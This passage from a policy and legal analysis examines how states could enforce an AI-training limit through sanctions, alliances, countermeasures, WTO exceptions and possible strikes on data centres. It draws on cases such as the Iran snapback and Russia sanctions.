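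The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed and the Council took no action, which showed that the snapback was automatic only if members agreed on who could trigger it.

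On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then restricted inspections, so the agency could not verify where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the option expired. They offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they judged that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes out of fifteen when it needed nine, so nobody had to use a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions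 returned on 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states had not met their own commitments under the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, the day the 2015 resolution was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that it had ended and that no sanctions were in force. The European Union had already restored its measures. Neither camp can resolve the disagreement in the Council, since each can veto the other's resolutions.

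The mechanism removed the need for a majority to authorize sanctions, but each government still had to apply them. China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil despite American sanctions, and it now had a stated legal reason to ignore the UN's sanctions too. The additional penalty was also modest because the United States had already cut Iran off from much of the world economy. An automatic penalty deters most when the target still has a lot to lose, and by 2025 Iran had less to lose because it had already been sanctioned and bombed.

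### Applying these designs to AI

An AI agreement would have better benefits to withhold than the IAEA has, because governments want advanced chips, access to the best models and entry to large markets. Withholding chips would also make the forbidden activity harder, as the Montreal Protocol's ban did. But a country that used CFCs needed new supplies every year, while B can train a model on chips it bought long ago. An embargo would slow B's next expansion without stopping a training run already under way, so it is better suited to restraining B over the long term than to stopping a final push.

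The cheapest penalties for outsiders to impose target the wrong product. If C taxes B's AI services, it collects revenue and may please its own developers, as in the climate club, but B may never sell the model it trained in secret. Stopping the chip shipment does more to hinder the training, but C bears the loss. Following the example of the Montreal fund, the other members could compensate C under rules agreed in advance. They would also need a ruling before anyone imposed the profitable penalties.

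A reversed veto could repair part of MIRI's draft, in which either superpower can block a finding against itself. Suppose chip deliveries to a member stopped 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue them. B could no longer protect itself by refusing consent, but A and B could each stop the other's deliveries with a false accusation. It would be safer to tie the penalty to something outsiders can check, such as whether B admitted inspectors by the deadline or could account for its registered chips. The job of C's officials would then be closer to checking a permit. Inspectors would still have to choose the right site, and the treaty would have to specify who may complain and whether a state that has broken the agreement loses that right.

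None of these designs has made a superpower give up something it considered vital. The United States dropped its steel tariffs, but they were worth little to it compared with access to world trade. It also helped lead the effort for the Montreal Protocol, whose first members accounted for most of the world's CFC use. A coalition without the United States and China would start with only a small share of the world's AI computing. It could still include some of the few companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so its strength would come from supplying them.

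## Statistical studies of sanctions, alliances and peace guarantees

Historical cases can show why the League of Nations never imposed an oil embargo on Italy or how the Montreal Protocol recruited members, but not how often such efforts succeed. To measure that, researchers have listed as many sanctions, alliances or ceasefires as they could find from a period of several decades and compared the outcomes. These lists include far more than the famous failures, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

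### Whether more participants help

For decades, statistical studies did not show that sanctions work better when more states take part. Most governments assume that they do, because the target has fewer places to buy and sell. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) noted that no test had found a significant benefit from cooperation, and that in at least four studies the most successful sanctions involved the least cooperation.

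Drezner looked for the reason in data that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had compiled on sanctions from 1914 to 1990. His main tests cover 110 episodes and exclude disputes that ended through regular military force. The main sanctioning state acted alone in 61 of them, and only ten involved significant cooperation. The participants in those ten had accounted for an average of 56% of the target's trade, compared with 18% for a state acting alone. Drezner measured how far the target met the stated demand and rated the size of its concession from 0 to 4.

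The effect of cooperation depended on whether an international organization had called for or enforced the sanctions, which happened in only 24 episodes. The table combines his estimates of the size of the concession. Zero represents a state acting alone without an organization's support, and a higher number means the target tends to concede more. The comparison assumes the sanctions do equal economic damage.

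| Cooperation from other states | Without an organization | With an organization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 |
| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | 0.5 |

The scale has no natural unit, but damage worth an extra 1% of the target's national output adds about 0.2. Larger coalitions did more damage, which would raise both figures in the bottom row by about 0.5. A large coalition without an organization would still do much worse than one state alone. A large coalition with an organization does better, but that estimate relies on very few episodes.

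Drezner found that sanctions did more damage as cooperation increased. This counts against smuggling as the reason informal coalitions do badly, because smuggling would have limited the damage. He instead blames governments that join and later drop out. A target that expects them to drop out has good reason to wait. In January 1980 the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, and the other main exporters promised not to take advantage. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina accepted. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons that year. The United States lifted the embargo in 1981.

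An organization can compensate members that lose trade, as happened for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. It can also reassure each government that the others are still enforcing the sanctions, and give ministers a reason to refuse exporters who want them lifted. In Drezner's account, the organization rarely needs to punish members that leave. This is encouraging for AI agreements because an agency could do all of this without any power over its members.

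Lisa Martin reached a compatible conclusion in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of 99 sanctions episodes after 1945. She examined how fully other states joined in, not whether the target gave way. Other states cooperated more when an institution had called for sanctions, and when the leading state showed it was serious by accepting significant costs itself.

But those costs also make the sanctions harder to sustain. Drezner estimates that when sanctions cost the leading state 0.1% of its national output, they lose as much effect as they would gain if the target lost another 3.8% of its output. Most sanctioning states in his data lost very little, so the estimate may not hold for larger losses. Still, a government that gives up its largest chip customer might persuade others to join the sanctions and then be unable to keep them up.

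The main weakness of this research is that organizations don't choose their cases at random. They may support sanctions only when their members already agree, in which case that agreement, not the organization, holds the coalition together. Drezner checked whether coalitions formed mainly in disputes that were harder from the start. He found no clear link to territorial disputes or earlier hostility, but both cooperation and institutional support were more common when another government was helping the target. He adjusted for that help, though a target with a powerful backer may also be more stubborn in ways the data don't measure.

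### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which then covered 1971 to 2000. This time they found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, and that the advantage depended on whether an institution was involved and how many issues were in dispute. When a coalition makes several demands, its members may care about different ones, so the target can satisfy some members with a partial concession. If C wanted inspectors admitted and another supplier wanted stolen models returned, B could split the coalition by granting one of these demands.

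Studies of two datasets have now found that sanctions are more likely to succeed when an institution is involved. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, by Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, also used TIES to test which variables still predict success when the others in the model change. Institutional involvement and severe costs to the target were among the few that did.

Studies may disagree about multilateral sanctions partly because they include different disputes. Suppose a state acting alone threatens 100 targets. Ten give in immediately, and 30 of the other 90 give in after it imposes sanctions. A coalition threatens another 100 targets, of which 50 give in immediately and 10 more give in after sanctions. The coalition has succeeded 60 times and the single state 40 times. But a study that counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20% for the coalition and 33% for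 the single state, because the easier targets had already given in to the coalition's threats.

TIES records threats for this reason, and its later version, by Morgan and Bapat with Yoshiharu Kobayashi, extends coverage to 1945–2005. It still cannot include threats that governments made privately, or threats that a target expected but nobody made. Governments may also threaten mainly the targets they expect to give in, which would make threats look more effective than they would be against other targets. If B never started a forbidden run because it expected a chip embargo, no dataset would count that as a success for the embargo.

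A larger collection, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, contains 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and now distinguishes unilateral from multilateral sanctions. More cases make the averages more precise, but they do not correct for threats that nobody recorded.

### Trading with the target

Studies of coalitions offer little evidence about states that never meant to join. Bryan Early examined such states in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), using data on American sanctions from 1950 to 2002. Some send the target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Others profit from the trade that the sanctioning state gives up. Both kinds of support make sanctions less likely to succeed.

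American allies were especially likely to engage in this trade because they had the commercial ties and could expect Washington to value the alliance too much to punish them severely. Dubai, a trading center in a country that relies on American protection, long supplied Iran with goods that American firms could not sell there directly. We therefore cannot assume that C will enforce an AI agreement just because it is friendly with A. As in similar studies, the trade may not explain why targets held out, since traders may be attracted to targets that were already likely to hold out for years.

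The largest recent test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted trade with Russia, but China, India, Turkey and most developing countries did not. Russia's trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024, then fell to about $228 billion in 2025, according to Chinese customs data. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group that tracks fuel shipments, calculated that China bought 47% of Russia's crude oil exports between December 2022 and September 2025, and India 38%.

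Some Western goods also kept reaching Russia through other countries. European exports to Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Kazakhstan jumped in 2022, with sharper rises for products that European firms were banned from selling to Russia. This route replaced only a small part of the lost trade. China mattered far more, because it could make many of the goods itself.

The replacements were expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that prices of Chinese goods subject to Western export controls rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but only 9% for buyers elsewhere. So the sanctions worked partly as a tax on Russia's imports, and figures for the value of trade overstate how much Russia received. The sanctions had not ended the war by the end of 2025.

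The coalition lasted longer than the exporters' promise in 1980. European Union members had to renew their main economic sanctions unanimously every six months, and they did so each time through 2025, sometimes after long disputes with Hungary. This fits Drezner's claim about organizations, although many members also had reason to continue because they feared Russia.

A tax of this kind would be less effective at enforcing a limit on AI training than at weakening an army over several years. If B expects a decisive advantage, it will pay 87% more for chips, and one willing seller could supply all it needs.

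### How often states honor their alliances

Alliances provide better evidence about promises made before a dispute. Early studies found that when war came, states joined their allies only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of the states that stayed out had not promised to fight in those wars, because some treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region and others require only consultation or neutrality. They compared each state's behavior with what its treaty required in wars between 1816 and 1944, and found that states kept their commitments 74.5% of the time.

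*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used a similar method for 1816 to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war 50% of the time, compared with 74.5% in the earlier study. Most of the difference comes from the added years, since the rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Updated data must explain the rest, because even the pre-1945 rate is below 74.5%.

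The fall is even steeper for defense pacts. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defense research institute, Storm (2023) counts 59 cases before 1945 in which war tested such a pact, and 43 from then until 2003. Storm's percentages imply that states kept their promises in 36 of the earlier cases and 6 of the later ones.

States may have become less reliable, but the counting rules also fit the later period poorly. They include only wars between states, so they leave out NATO's invocation of its defense clause against a terrorist group after the attacks of 11 September 2001. War tested 53% of the alliances in force before 1945 but only 19% of those in force later. The untested alliances include NATO during the Cold War, when it may have deterred any attack.

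A state also counts as helping only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. By that standard, the United States honored none of the defense commitments that war tested between 1945 and 2003. Storm identifies five such commitments, and they show that the total means little. Two arise from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

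Another case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. China shelled islands that Taiwan held near the Chinese coast, and the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships most of the way to them. The islands remained in Taiwan's hands. The data record a broken promise because the United States did not join the fighting, although its treaty with Taiwan required it only to "act to meet the common danger" under its own constitutional procedures.

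Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, tried several sets of rules on updated data. They estimate that members fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. Multilateral alliances did worse after 1945, but a few closely related cases explain this. Governments may also prefer to put unreliable partners in multilateral alliances, where other members can make up for them. That would give these alliances a worse record even if their size did no harm.

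These rates could be too low or too high for an AI agreement. C would have to stop a shipment, which is much easier than fighting a war, and the data don't count that kind of help. But allies usually choose each other because they share an enemy, and C may have no quarrel with B.

Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, report that geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to back out explain a state's reliability as an ally better than its domestic institutions do. Between 1816 and 1944, major powers broke their alliance promises more often than other states. States whose power or policymaking had changed since they signed also broke their promises more often. This is a bad sign for AI agreements, because AI might rapidly change the balance of power.

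### Outsiders who keep former enemies apart

Two rivals that agree to limit AI would face a problem that also arises when civil wars end. A rebel army that disarms can no longer punish the government for breaking its promises. Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that fear of disarming, more than disagreement about terms, keeps civil wars going. She found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiated settlements ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars.

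Walter studied 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if it kept the peace for at least five years. Negotiations succeeded whenever an outside state was willing to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. But only 17 of the wars had formal talks, so a few different outcomes would change the result a lot. Outsiders may also offer to enforce a settlement only when they think both sides want it, in which case the guarantee is partly a sign that peace was already likely.

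The outsiders in the wars Walter studied could also overpower either side, or at least seriously harm it with tolerable losses of their own. No outsider could do that to both the United States and China. Walter's result is therefore good evidence that a credible enforcer would help rivals disarm, but it doesn't show where two superpowers could find one.

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna measured how long 48 ceasefires lasted in wars between states after 1945. Peace lasted longer when the agreement provided for demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to resolve disputes or an explicit guarantee by a third party. She adjusted for other influences on the danger of war, such as the two states' history of conflict and how decisively the last war had ended.

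Without such adjustments, peacekeeping can look useless. Suppose war resumes after 60% of dangerous ceasefires without peacekeepers, 40% of dangerous ceasefires with them, and 20% of safe ceasefires without them. If the UN sends peacekeepers only to the dangerous ceasefires, a simple comparison will show war resuming twice as often where peacekeepers went (40% against 20%), even though they prevented a third of the wars expected there. Fortna's later work on civil wars found that peacekeepers did tend to go to the more difficult cases. Studies of guarantees by individual states might have the opposite bias, if governments avoid promising to act where they expect trouble.

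Peacekeepers on a border between states also depend on consent. Egypt ordered the UN force out of Sinai in May 1967, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later. The force's departure at least gave Israel a clear warning, and A would also get one if B expelled inspectors from its data centers.

The Korean armistice of 1953 is the closest case to a US-China agreement under outside inspection. Its signatories included Chinese and American generals, and it barred both sides from reinforcing their armies with new weapons. Teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to check shipments at ten ports. The American-led command accused North Korea of evading the inspections, stopped them in the South in 1956, and announced the next year that it would no longer observe the weapons ban. In 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea.

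The ceasefire survived because each side still had an army to deter the other. It would count as a success in a study of whether fighting resumed, but its ban on new weapons, the part most like a limit on AI, lasted only about four years. The four neutral countries could report what they saw at the ports but could not make either side comply.

### Whether enforcement clauses make treaties work

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and co-authors combined the results of 224 studies of the effects of treaties in many fields. Agreements on trade and finance generally achieved their aims, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not, or did harm. Enforcement was the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed able to improve results in these less successful fields.

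This favors including penalties in an AI agreement, since a limit on training is more like a security or environmental treaty than a trade deal. But the review combines very different outcomes, from tariffs to torture, and few of the treaties in the less successful fields have strong penalties. It also doesn't separate penalties that an injured state imposes from those that depend on bystanders, so it doesn't show which kind an AI treaty should use.

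Governments' reasons for including or omitting penalties also affect the outcome. They may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may include penalties because the treaty requires difficult changes. Enforcement would then look less effective than it is, because a treaty without penalties may have an excellent record only because it required very little. In one group of environmental agreements, the correlation between how much members had to change and how much enforcement the agreement provided was 0.74.

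### When the target is the United States or China

These datasets all contain few attempts to coerce a superpower. Arab oil producers embargoed the United States in 1973 for supporting Israel, and lifted the embargo in March 1974 without having ended that support. Oil companies had redirected supplies from other countries to the United States, so Americans suffered mainly from the producers' cuts in total output, which also hurt other oil importers. The United States embargoed China for two decades after 1950, but its allies eased their own restrictions much earlier. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the G7 countries suspended loans and high-level contacts with China, but Japan began to resume lending the following year.

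A handful of cases cannot give a reliable success rate. Even if five independent attempts had all failed, the true chance of success could be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would fail about 5% of the time. The cases also differed in aim and method, and none was an attempt to stop a superpower from building something it thought would decide its future.

Averages from smaller targets probably overstate how well sanctions would work against China or the United States. Even in the ten episodes with significant cooperation, sanctions cost the target only 3.6% of its national output on average. China's economy is about ten times the size of Russia's, so outsiders would have to give up far more trade to impose the same proportional loss on it. The estimates suggest that sanctions work less well as their cost to the state leading them rises. China and the United States can also retaliate,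 and either can offer a wavering government much more than a 25% premium on grain.

The results are more useful when a smaller state commits a violation that both superpowers oppose. C could then expect a large coalition to have the backing of an organization, with few important suppliers outside the coalition. Sanctions have the best record under these conditions, although even then the target has often held out.

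## What international law lets an uninjured state do

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit AI training, B breaks the limit, and state C, which has signed nothing, wants to help punish B. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state agrees to them. C therefore has no duty to help enforce the limit, and B did not wrong C by breaking it.

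When states A and B make a treaty, a third state, C, takes on a duty under it only by accepting that duty expressly in writing. If A and B intend to give a right to C, or to all states, C is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise. Two superpowers could therefore give every government the right to demand an explanation of a suspicious data center without asking any of them to sign, but they could not oblige C to stop selling chips without its written acceptance.

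A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, meaning that states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Custom tends to form slowly, and opposition from the states most affected can prevent it from forming.

C's possible responses to B range from a public complaint to an airstrike, and the more forceful ones need a stronger justification.

### Criticism and unfriendly acts

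C may criticize B, publish its satellite images, recall its ambassador or end voluntary aid. These are retorsions, unfriendly acts that break no legal duty to their target. C may take them without proving or even alleging a violation. A paper from the Council of the EU uses the same distinction to sort Europe's responses to the invasion of Ukraine into those that did not infringe Russia's rights and those that did and so needed a justification.

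A chip embargo is a retorsion only if it breaks no promise C has made to B. If the two have no trade agreement, C can refuse to sell for any reason. If both belong to the WTO, whose rules generally forbid export bans, C needs an exception or some other legal excuse.

### Who counts as injured

The standard rules on responding to a breach are the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted them in 2001 and later published them with a commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary international law.

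Under Article 42, B injures a state by breaking a duty it owed to that state individually. If B owed the duty to a group of states, a member counts as injured if the breach specially affects it, as when pollution of the high seas washes up on one country's beaches. Every member counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them. One example the Commission gives is a disarmament treaty, in which each party keeps its promise only if the others do.

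A limit on AI training would fit that description well. If C had joined the agreement, it could count as injured by a serious breach even if it had no measurable loss, and could respond in its own right. The Commission wanted the category to stay narrow, so a late declaration of twenty chips would be unlikely to qualify, while a secret training run far above the limit might. But under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of such a treaty also lets each party suspend it towards all the others, so the classification that lets C act against B may also let C start training.

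Article 48 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers states that are not injured. A member of a group may hold B responsible for breaking a duty that protects the group's collective interest, and any state may do so if B owed the duty to the international community as a whole. These states can demand that B stop, give assurances that it will not repeat the breach, and make reparation to the victims, but they cannot claim compensation for themselves. If C has not joined the agreement, it could use Article 48 only if B owed the duty to the whole international community.

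### Going to court for everyone

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, introduced obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all") in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. Belgium had sued Spain over the losses of Belgian shareholders in a company registered in Canada. The Court rejected the claim because only Canada could complain on the company's behalf, but it added that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole and that every state has a legal interest in them. Its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery.

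In 2012 the Court applied similar reasoning to a treaty. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. The Court held that any party to the UN's torture convention could demand this without showing that the breach had specially affected it, because each party owed the duty to all the others. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

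In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar, a country on another continent, under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. The International Court of Justice rejected this objection in 2022, even though neighboring Bangladesh had taken in most of the refugees and was more affected.

The ICJ ordered Myanmar to take interim protective measures about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, but hearings on the merits began only in January 2026. An AI developer could train several generations of models between the filing and those hearings. Even if an uninjured state has a legal interest in a case, the ICJ has jurisdiction only if the accused state has consented to it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and both opted out of the clause in the Genocide Convention that The Gambia used.

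### Could all states be owed a ban on dangerous training?

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. It concluded that states' duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases are owed to everyone, because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. Those duties include the duty under customary law to prevent significant environmental harm beyond a state's borders. Advisory opinions are not binding, but no state can veto the Assembly's request for one.

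The argument for extending this to AI is that a superintelligence that could kill people everywhere would threaten an even more basic common interest. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says existing law arguably already requires governments to take care when they let companies develop AI agents on their territory. A state may be responsible for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, even though an agent's actions are not automatically the state's own.

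This is unlikely to amount to a ban. The duty is to take reasonable care, so B could point to its safety tests and licensing rules even if the model later proved dangerous. States have no general practice of treating large training runs as unlawful. The climate opinion also rested on a broad scientific consensus, whereas experts disagree widely about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic. C might have a case if B ignored clear warnings about a particular system, but a claim based only on the size of the run would probably fail today. A treaty with wide membership would give its members a much stronger claim against each other.

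### Countermeasures by states that were not injured

A countermeasure is an act by state C that would normally break a duty to state B but is excused because B broke the law first. Its purpose must be to make B comply, so C must end it once B complies. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. C must first call on B to comply, announce the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before then.

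A proportionate response need not be identical to the violation. A 1978 arbitration arose from France's refusal to let an American airline switch to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this response, even though it cost Air France more than the refusal cost the American airline, because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to American air transport policy in general. By the same logic, a chip embargo could be proportionate to a training violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

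A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If B turns out to be innocent, C has committed the only breach and owes reparation. On A's accusation alone, C put the chance that B had cheated at one in three, so it would be twice as likely to be acting against an innocent state as a guilty one. The risk of owing reparation is another reason for C to wait for inspectors.

The analysis so far assumes that C is injured. In 2000 the Commission provisionally adopted a rule that would have let other states take countermeasures at an injured state's request, or on their own initiative after a serious breach of a duty owed to the whole international community. Spain called it correct, and France and Italy seemed willing to accept it. China, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Cuba wanted it deleted, and China warned that it could become a pretext for power politics. Several smaller states feared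 that powerful ones would abuse it.

The final version, Article 54, preserves whatever right uninjured states have to take "lawful measures" and leaves open whether those include countermeasures. The International Law Commission described practice at the time as "limited and rather embryonic".

Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Italy and Costa Rica have supported a right of uninjured states to take countermeasures, and in 2024 the Dutch government endorsed it for serious breaches. France rejected such collective countermeasures in its statement on cyber operations, and Canada has found too little state practice to support them in that field. China describes the law as disputed. The United States has avoided the question in Ukraine's case by claiming to be injured itself, as an ally that financed Ukraine's economy and army.

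*Third-Party Countermeasures* argues that sanctions by uninjured states are not enough to create a rule of customary law. Governments usually defend their sanctions as foreign policy, so their conduct does not show that they believe the law lets uninjured states break duties owed to the target. Others infer that belief from the sanctions, since governments justify them by pointing to the target's violations. The sceptical reading fits the evidence better, because most sanctions come from a small group of mainly Western states, which have rarely claimed this right even when they had to defend themselves in court.

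C may be able to help A without claiming a right to take countermeasures itself. *Countermeasures of Others* discusses statements on cyber operations in which governments suggest cooperating, such as by supporting an injured state's own response. C could give A evidence or technical help for a lawful countermeasure. But if C itself broke a promise to B, A's injury would not clearly excuse the breach.

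### Russia's frozen reserves

The argument over Russia's central bank reserves shows how cautious governments become when they must justify an action as a countermeasure. After the 2022 invasion, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of these reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Confiscating the reserves would be harder to defend than freezing them, and even the freeze is contested. International law protects a central bank's property from foreign courts, but lawyers disagree about whether it also protects that property from government orders.

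Kamminga (2023), in *Confiscating Russia's Frozen Central Bank Assets*, accepts that confiscation would normally be unlawful but defends it as a countermeasure to make Russia stop its aggression. The Kyiv School of Economics (2024) likewise argues that states other than Ukraine may act. *Repurposing Frozen Russian Assets* (2023), by PILPG, a nonprofit that advises governments on law, finds no exception to immunity that would permit seizure. Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* explains that lawyers dispute whether states other than Ukraine can take countermeasures at all, whether handing over the money would induce Russia to comply, and whether anyone could reverse the transfer. Russia has an incentive to change course while doing so would get its frozen money back, but it loses that incentive once Ukraine has spent the money.

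The European Union has so far not used the principal of Russia's frozen reserves. In 2024 it began using the profits on the reserves for Ukraine, and the G7 arranged about $50 billion in loans for Ukraine that those profits would repay. In December 2025 EU leaders considered a much larger loan backed by the reserves themselves. Belgium feared that it alone would face Russian lawsuits and retaliation, and wanted the other members to share the risk without limit. The leaders instead agreed to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit.

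Legal doubt was only one of the obstacles, and we cannot tell how much it mattered compared with fear for Europe's financial reputation. But it gave the most exposed state a respectable reason to refuse, even though Russia had openly invaded its neighbor. A chip supplier in C's position could use the same argument.

### From impartial neutrals to sanctions

A century earlier, the law would have forbidden many of these sanctions against a state at war, because neutral states had to be impartial. Under a Hague convention of 1907, for example, a neutral that restricted arms exports had to restrict them for both sides. If it cut off only the aggressor, it broke its duties as a neutral and gave the aggressor a legal ground for war.

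In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Once aggressive war was illegal, they argue, outsiders no longer had to treat an aggressor and its victim alike, and states could enforce the law with economic sanctions instead of war. Robert Jackson, the American attorney general, used this reasoning in 1941 to defend sending arms to Britain while the United States was officially neutral.

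The change was slower and less complete than the date suggests. Switzerland still cited neutrality when it refused to ban imports from Italy in 1935, and some lawyers give more weight to the UN Charter of 1945. Lim and Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, note that many non-Western governments condemned Russia's invasion but kept out of what they regarded as economic warfare. Lim and Mitchell think current law does not rule out collective countermeasures, but also want to accommodate states that choose non-alignment. The law now generally permits outsiders to take sides against an aggressor, but requires them to join in sanctions only if the Security Council orders it.

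Neutrality matters to an AI agreement only if the dispute becomes a war. A training violation would not start a war, but a strike on B's data center might. If A attacked first, most lawyers would probably regard A as the aggressor. Under Hathaway and Shapiro's account, C could then take sides against A, even if B had broken the agreement.

### Trade bans and the WTO

WTO law is a more immediate problem for most governments because it limits bans on goods and discrimination between trading partners. A parallel agreement covers many services. But a member may take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in a few situations, including trade that supplies a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

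The United States holds that each government judges for itself whether its security interests justify trade restrictions, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory because relations between the two countries had plainly become an emergency, but it held that panels could check whether an emergency existed and whether the restrictions had a plausible connection to the security interest. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminum was such an emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

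An embargo on chips for B's military laboratories would fit these exceptions well. An embargo on a commercial developer would be harder to defend, though C could argue that the secret pursuit of superintelligence had created an international crisis. C would have the weakest case for banning imports of unrelated goods from B, such as furniture, because it would have to explain how the ban protects its essential security.

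A separate exception allows measures necessary to protect human life. It justifies a ban on importing a dangerous model more easily than a ban on all AI services from the country that trained it, because the other services may be harmless. Even the narrower ban must not discriminate arbitrarily, so C could not exclude the model while admitting an equally dangerous one from A.

If C has no exception, it might plead necessity. The International Law Commission allows a state to break a duty when this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The ICJ considered this plea in 1997, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared ecological damage. The court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough, but found that the danger Hungary feared was too uncertain and that Hungary had other options. B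 would make the same objection to warnings about superintelligence.

### Striking a data center

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 in their draft treaty. They argue that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, and that its speed and scale may require pre-emptive action. The middle-power coalition makes a similar claim for extreme cases.

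The best argument for this reading is that a rule against acting first assumes that the victim can survive the first attack. Many governments accept that a state may respond to an attack that is about to happen. The classic test, from a US-British dispute over the burning of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a need for self-defense that leaves no moment for deliberation. Some lawyers would instead ask whether the state has its last chance to prevent an attack. If a model could escape human control as soon as training finished, that last chance might come during training on B's chips.

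But a training run is not an armed attack, and B may not intend to attack anyone. The last-chance argument relaxes the requirement that an attack be imminent, but it still requires an expected attack. The danger here would come from an accident, or from B's later use of an advantage it does not yet have. It is also hard to show that force is necessary when experts disagree about the danger. If a government could bomb a rival's laboratory because of what its technology might become, the self-defense exception would permit attacks on much of military research, and the rival could claim self-defense against the bombing.

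Past cases provide little support for the draft. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 destruction of an Iraqi reactor, which Israel had called self-defense. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. These show that governments sometimes use sabotage or force against weapons programs, but other states have not generally accepted a right to do so. None of these cases involved civilian computing that hospitals and banks in several countries might also depend on.

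An uninjured state has even less right to use force than an injured one. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ held that a state can use force to defend another only if the other has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. State C could not strike state B just because state A had shown it convincing evidence that B had broken an AI agreement. A plea of necessity would not justify the strike either, because it cannot excuse aggression.

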